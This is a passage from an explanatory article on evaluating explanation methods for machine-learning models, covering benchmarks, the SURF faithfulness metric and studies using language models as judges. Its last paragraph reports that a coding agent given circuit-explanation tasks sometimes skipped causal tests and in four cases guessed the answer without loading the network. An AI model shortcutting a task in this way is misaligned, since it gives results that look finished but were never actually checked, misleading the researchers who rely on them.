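Arras and colleagues avoid this problem with computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the heatmap should highlight the sphere. The background contains no useful information, by design. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones. It uses two measures:

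mass accuracy = importance inside the object / importance in the whole picture

rank accuracy = share of the K most important pixels that lie inside the object, where K is the object's size in pixels

Suppose the object covers four pixels with importance 3, 2, 2 and 1. One background pixel has 2.5, and the other background pixels have small values that add up to 9.5. Mass accuracy is 8/20 = 0.40, while rank accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75, because three of the four highest values are on the object. Many small background values therefore lower mass accuracy much more than rank accuracy.

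The correct region is less certain for complex questions. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the relevant objects could be the cube, the objects to its left, or both, so the benchmark offers several versions of the correct region. Arras and colleagues report each method's results with the settings that worked best on the benchmark, but someone explaining an ordinary model can't choose settings this way because they don't know the correct regions. Even with a perfect score, we wouldn't know whether the network used the sphere's colour or its shine.

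### Measuring the faithfulness of concept explanations

Concept explanations allow a different test, because they contain numbers that should add up to something like the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that earlier evaluations were too generous. Some deleted concepts, although it is unclear how to remove one without disturbing others. Others rebuilt the output with calculations much more complicated than a reader could do with the explanation.

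Their measure, SURF, uses only a weighted sum:

estimated class score = sum of (amount of each concept × its importance for the class)

A program converts these scores into probabilities and compares them with the model's:

error = ½ × sum over all classes of |model's probability − estimated probability|

Suppose the model gives wolf 0.70, husky 0.20 and fox 0.10, and the explanation implies 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The explanation gets the top answer right but the alternatives wrong, so the error is ½ × (0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

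To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja took an explanation that was exactly right, the weights of the network's own last layer, and randomised it in two stages. They compared SURF with measures from two earlier concept methods, C-SHAP and ICE. A good measure should report more error as the explanation gets more random:

| Explanation | C-SHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
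| Exact | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importance scores | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importance scores | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

C-SHAP's measure gave the completely random explanation the best score. ICE's measure didn't detect random importance scores because it doesn't use importance scores. SURF ranked all three explanations correctly, but the test favors it. SURF computes a weighted sum, as the last layer does, so the exact explanation is guaranteed to have an error of zero.

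Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven concept methods on pictures of everyday objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Error | Same top answer as the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For CRAFT, this is hard to reconcile with the forward simulation experiment, in which people who studied its explanations predicted about 94% of a wolf classifier's answers. CRAFT's error is about as large as that of random explanations, yet its top answer usually matches the model's. This is probably because its importance scores are on a different scale from the class scores, which makes the estimated probabilities nearly equal. CRAFT also finds the concepts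 for each class from pictures of that class alone, while SURF applies them to every picture. The error matters to an auditor who wants to reconstruct the whole output, but someone who wants to know why the model chose "wolf" over "husky" may not need the exact probabilities.

SURF works only for a network's last layer. It also says nothing about whether people can recognise the concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge.

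### XAI-Arena

None of these metrics measures whether an explanation is clear, so some researchers now ask a language model. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, built the most extensive system of this kind for comparing explanation methods. The models they explained make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer will cancel a phone contract. The explanations came from five methods:

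- SHAP and LIME score each attribute's influence on one prediction. (LIME comes from the paper with the wolves and huskies.)
- DiCE gives counterfactuals.
- Partial dependence plots show how predictions change as one attribute changes.
- Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a program shuffles an attribute's values.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each prompt described the task, the type of model and the explanation, and told the judge to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge. The judge scored eight criteria from 1 to 7 and justified each score in a sentence. This produced 17,252 records with 138,016 ratings. The main analysis uses the 9,988 records for explanations in text form. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated these with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to see whether another judge would rank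 the explanations similarly:

| Criterion | Average from GPT-5.4 | Correlation with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 5.70 | 0.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | 5.03 | 0.80 |
| Interpretability | 4.82 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 4.23 | 0.71 |
| Task adequacy | 4.09 | 0.39 |
| Trust calibration | 3.77 | 0.42 |
| Transparency | 3.03 | 0.67 |
| Actionability | 2.89 | 0.54 |

A third judge, the smaller Mistral Small 4, agreed less. On interpretability, its ratings had almost no relation to Claude's (−0.015).

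No method scored highest on every criterion. SHAP scored highest for faithfulness and transparency, DiCE for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance for simplicity and interpretability. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower when told to act as an end user than when told to act as a developer. This difference is plausible, but both ratings come from the same model with different instructions. The comparison with people averaged scores across the roles, so it can't show whether real managers or end users would give similar scores.

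#### Text with and without a plot

For every method except DiCE, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also tested explanations that combined the text with a plot. Average ratings were higher with the plot on all eight criteria. Explanations ranked very similarly in the two formats, with correlations between 0.885 and 0.957, so the plot mostly raised ratings without changing the ranking.

That bonus is reasonable for clarity but harder to justify for faithfulness, because a SHAP plot displays the same kind of scores as the text, and plotting them can't make them closer to what the model computes. The presentation apparently influenced the judge's ratings, as it often does with people. The human study included two SHAP explanations with plots, but the published comparison between people and the judge covers only text.

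#### What the correlation of 0.693 means

For that comparison, 48 people rated explanations of one prediction about a phone customer, using the same eight criteria. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.693, which Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present as strong agreement. It comes from 32 pairs of averages, for four explanations on eight criteria, and pooling the criteria can produce a high correlation even when people and the judge disagree about which explanation is better. An invented example with two explanations shows how:

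| Rating | People | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity of A | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Clarity of B | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Actionability of A | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Actionability of B | 2.8 | 3.2 |

People prefer A to B on both clarity and actionability, while the judge prefers B. The rank correlation over all four rows is still 0.6, because both people and the judge score clarity higher than actionability. GPT-5.4's average scores range from 2.89 to 5.70 across the criteria, so much of the 0.693 correlation could also come from differences between criteria.

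Someone choosing between explanations needs the correlation within each criterion, which was calculated from only four items. It was 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed people's order. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so a judge guessing at random on eight independent criteria would have about a 29% chance of matching people's order perfectly at least once. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the results for individual criteria exploratory. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether GPT-5.4 can choose the explanation that people would prefer.

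#### Ratings of faithfulness

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the judge's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with automated metrics. The ratings correlated strongly with stability (0.749 for the attributes' ranking) but hardly at all with a deletion test (−0.127).

The judge received each explanation separately, so it could not detect whether the explanation would change with a slightly different input. A likelier reason for the correlation is that SHAP tends to be more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out. Their faithfulness ratings differed by 2.23 points on a seven-point scale, although both methods produce lists of attributes with weights. The prompt named the method, and GPT-5.4's training data presumably included a great deal about the reputations of SHAP and LIME. Swapping the two names while leaving the numbers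 unchanged would be a simple way to test whether the names affected the ratings.

The correlation of 0.8 with people doesn't validate these ratings either, because neither the people nor the judge could see inside the model.

### Judges of picture explanations and software bugs

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, did a larger check. Four models that process pictures and text classified photographs and explained their answers, and a version of GPT-5 scored the explanations on nine criteria. Three researchers then scored a sample of 192, with two of them rating each one. The correlations between the judge and the researchers were:

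| Criterion | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Covers the important things in the picture | 0.741 |
| Comprehensible | 0.732 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.729 |
| Distinguishes the class from the alternatives | 0.656 |
| Logically coherent | 0.624 |
| Specific | 0.607 |
| Concise | 0.498 |
| Free of invented details | 0.376 |
| Counts things correctly | 0.234 |

These figures are better evidence than the pooled correlation in XAI-Arena because each one covers many explanations on a single criterion. Pooling may still have raised the correlations somewhat, because the sample mixed ordinary sentences with formal statements like those in an ontology, and the judge scored the formal ones much lower on several criteria. If the researchers also scored them lower, the correlations would be higher even if the researchers and the judge disagreed about explanations in the same format.

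The two weakest results concern facts that anyone could check against the picture. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues say that few explanations contained invented details, which left little variation to rank, and that the researchers also found counting difficult. Both points are fair, but a judge that is best at assessing writing and worst at checking facts would be a poor defence against a fluent false explanation. None of the nine criteria concerned what the classifier had computed.

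In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), three language models judged explanations of software bugs. Twelve people with a background in software engineering gave 24 explanations a pass or fail on four criteria, and so did the judges:

| Criterion | Passes from people | Passes from judges | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
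| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Suggests a useful next step | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Brief enough | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria but not on brevity. The table doesn't support the claim about the first three. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time, slightly more than the actual judges did on every criterion. Corrected for chance, agreement is close to zero. The published figures also imply that each of the 24 explanations got a pass from most participants on the first three criteria. The study therefore couldn't test whether the judges would reject a clearly bad explanation, because it didn't include any.

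Their other test is more informative because it checks the explanations' scores against a practical result rather than opinions. They asked language models to repair the bugs and compared the results with the scores, which combined the judges' verdicts with two simple automatic checks. With one model, repairs succeeded 89% of the time after explanations in the top-scoring quarter, 34% after those in the bottom quarter, and 50% without any explanation. However, easier bugs might produce both better explanations and more successful repairs.

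### Judges with access to the right answer

Language models judge explanations better when they can compare them with correct ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of *circuits*, groups of components inside a network that together perform a task. The researchers used 84 small networks built from known programs, so they knew what each component did. Two judges compared each explanation with the correct description and scored it as wrong, partly correct or correct. The researchers kept the lower score to be strict.

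The judges' scores agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.76 on a sample of 68 descriptions of components and 0.80 on descriptions of the whole task. The judges only had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing, which suits language models, and not whether a description was true of a network, which is much harder.

Language models can also write and score descriptions of a network's internal features. The usual procedure has three steps:

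1. One language model receives passages in which each word is marked with the feature's activity, and writes a short description.
2. A second one receives only the description and new passages, and predicts the activity for each word.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity.

This is forward simulation with a language model in place of the participant. The result depends heavily on the passages. Suppose a feature responds to pale surfaces, but its description is "snow" (invented numbers):

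| Word | snow | on | the | roof | white | sand | by | water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded activity | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "snow" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99 on the first four words, which makes the description seem almost perfect, but only 0.67 on all eight. Researchers will miss this kind of mistake if they test a description only on passages like those that inspired it.

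### What repeatable scores are good for

A language-model judge can apply the same instructions to thousands of explanations without fatigue. It can help find unreadable explanations before a study with people, or detect that a software update has made explanations longer and vaguer. When comparing two versions, bias in the judge does little harm as long as it affects both equally.

However, a judge's repeatability needs testing. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues fixed their judge's settings but acknowledge that its answers could still vary between runs. Porbeck and colleagues asked each judge about the same explanation 12 times. When judging whether an explanation identified the problem, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict all 12 times for only 37.5% of the explanations, while the other two judges did so for 91.7%.

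A language model can judge consistently and still be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same verdict on brevity every time for 91.7% of the explanations and passed nearly all of them, while people passed only 58%. Asking it again would have produced the same lenient verdict. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and language models trained on similar text may not. For example, the four judges that preferred OCCAM's ontology-based reports could all have been biased toward a certain style.

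The main problem with judging faithfulness is missing evidence. A judge given the husky picture, the answer "wolf" and the explanation "pointed ears, grey coat" cannot tell that the classifier used the snow. A more capable judge might flag the explanation because classifiers often rely on backgrounds, but it would also flag the same explanation from a classifier that really did use the ears. The fact that SHAP is usually more faithful than LIME is also evidence, but only about the methods on average, so it can't identify which explanation is wrong.

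Researchers can supply the missing evidence by giving the judge the classifier's answers for the same dog on grass and on sand. They can also let a language model run such experiments itself. Khan and colleagues built an agent that proposes what a component does, changes the component's activity and checks whether the network's output changes as predicted. With the best of four language models, it described 83% of the tasks correctly. When they gave a general coding agent 31 of the same tasks without prescribing these steps, it ran a causal test in only 15. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network.
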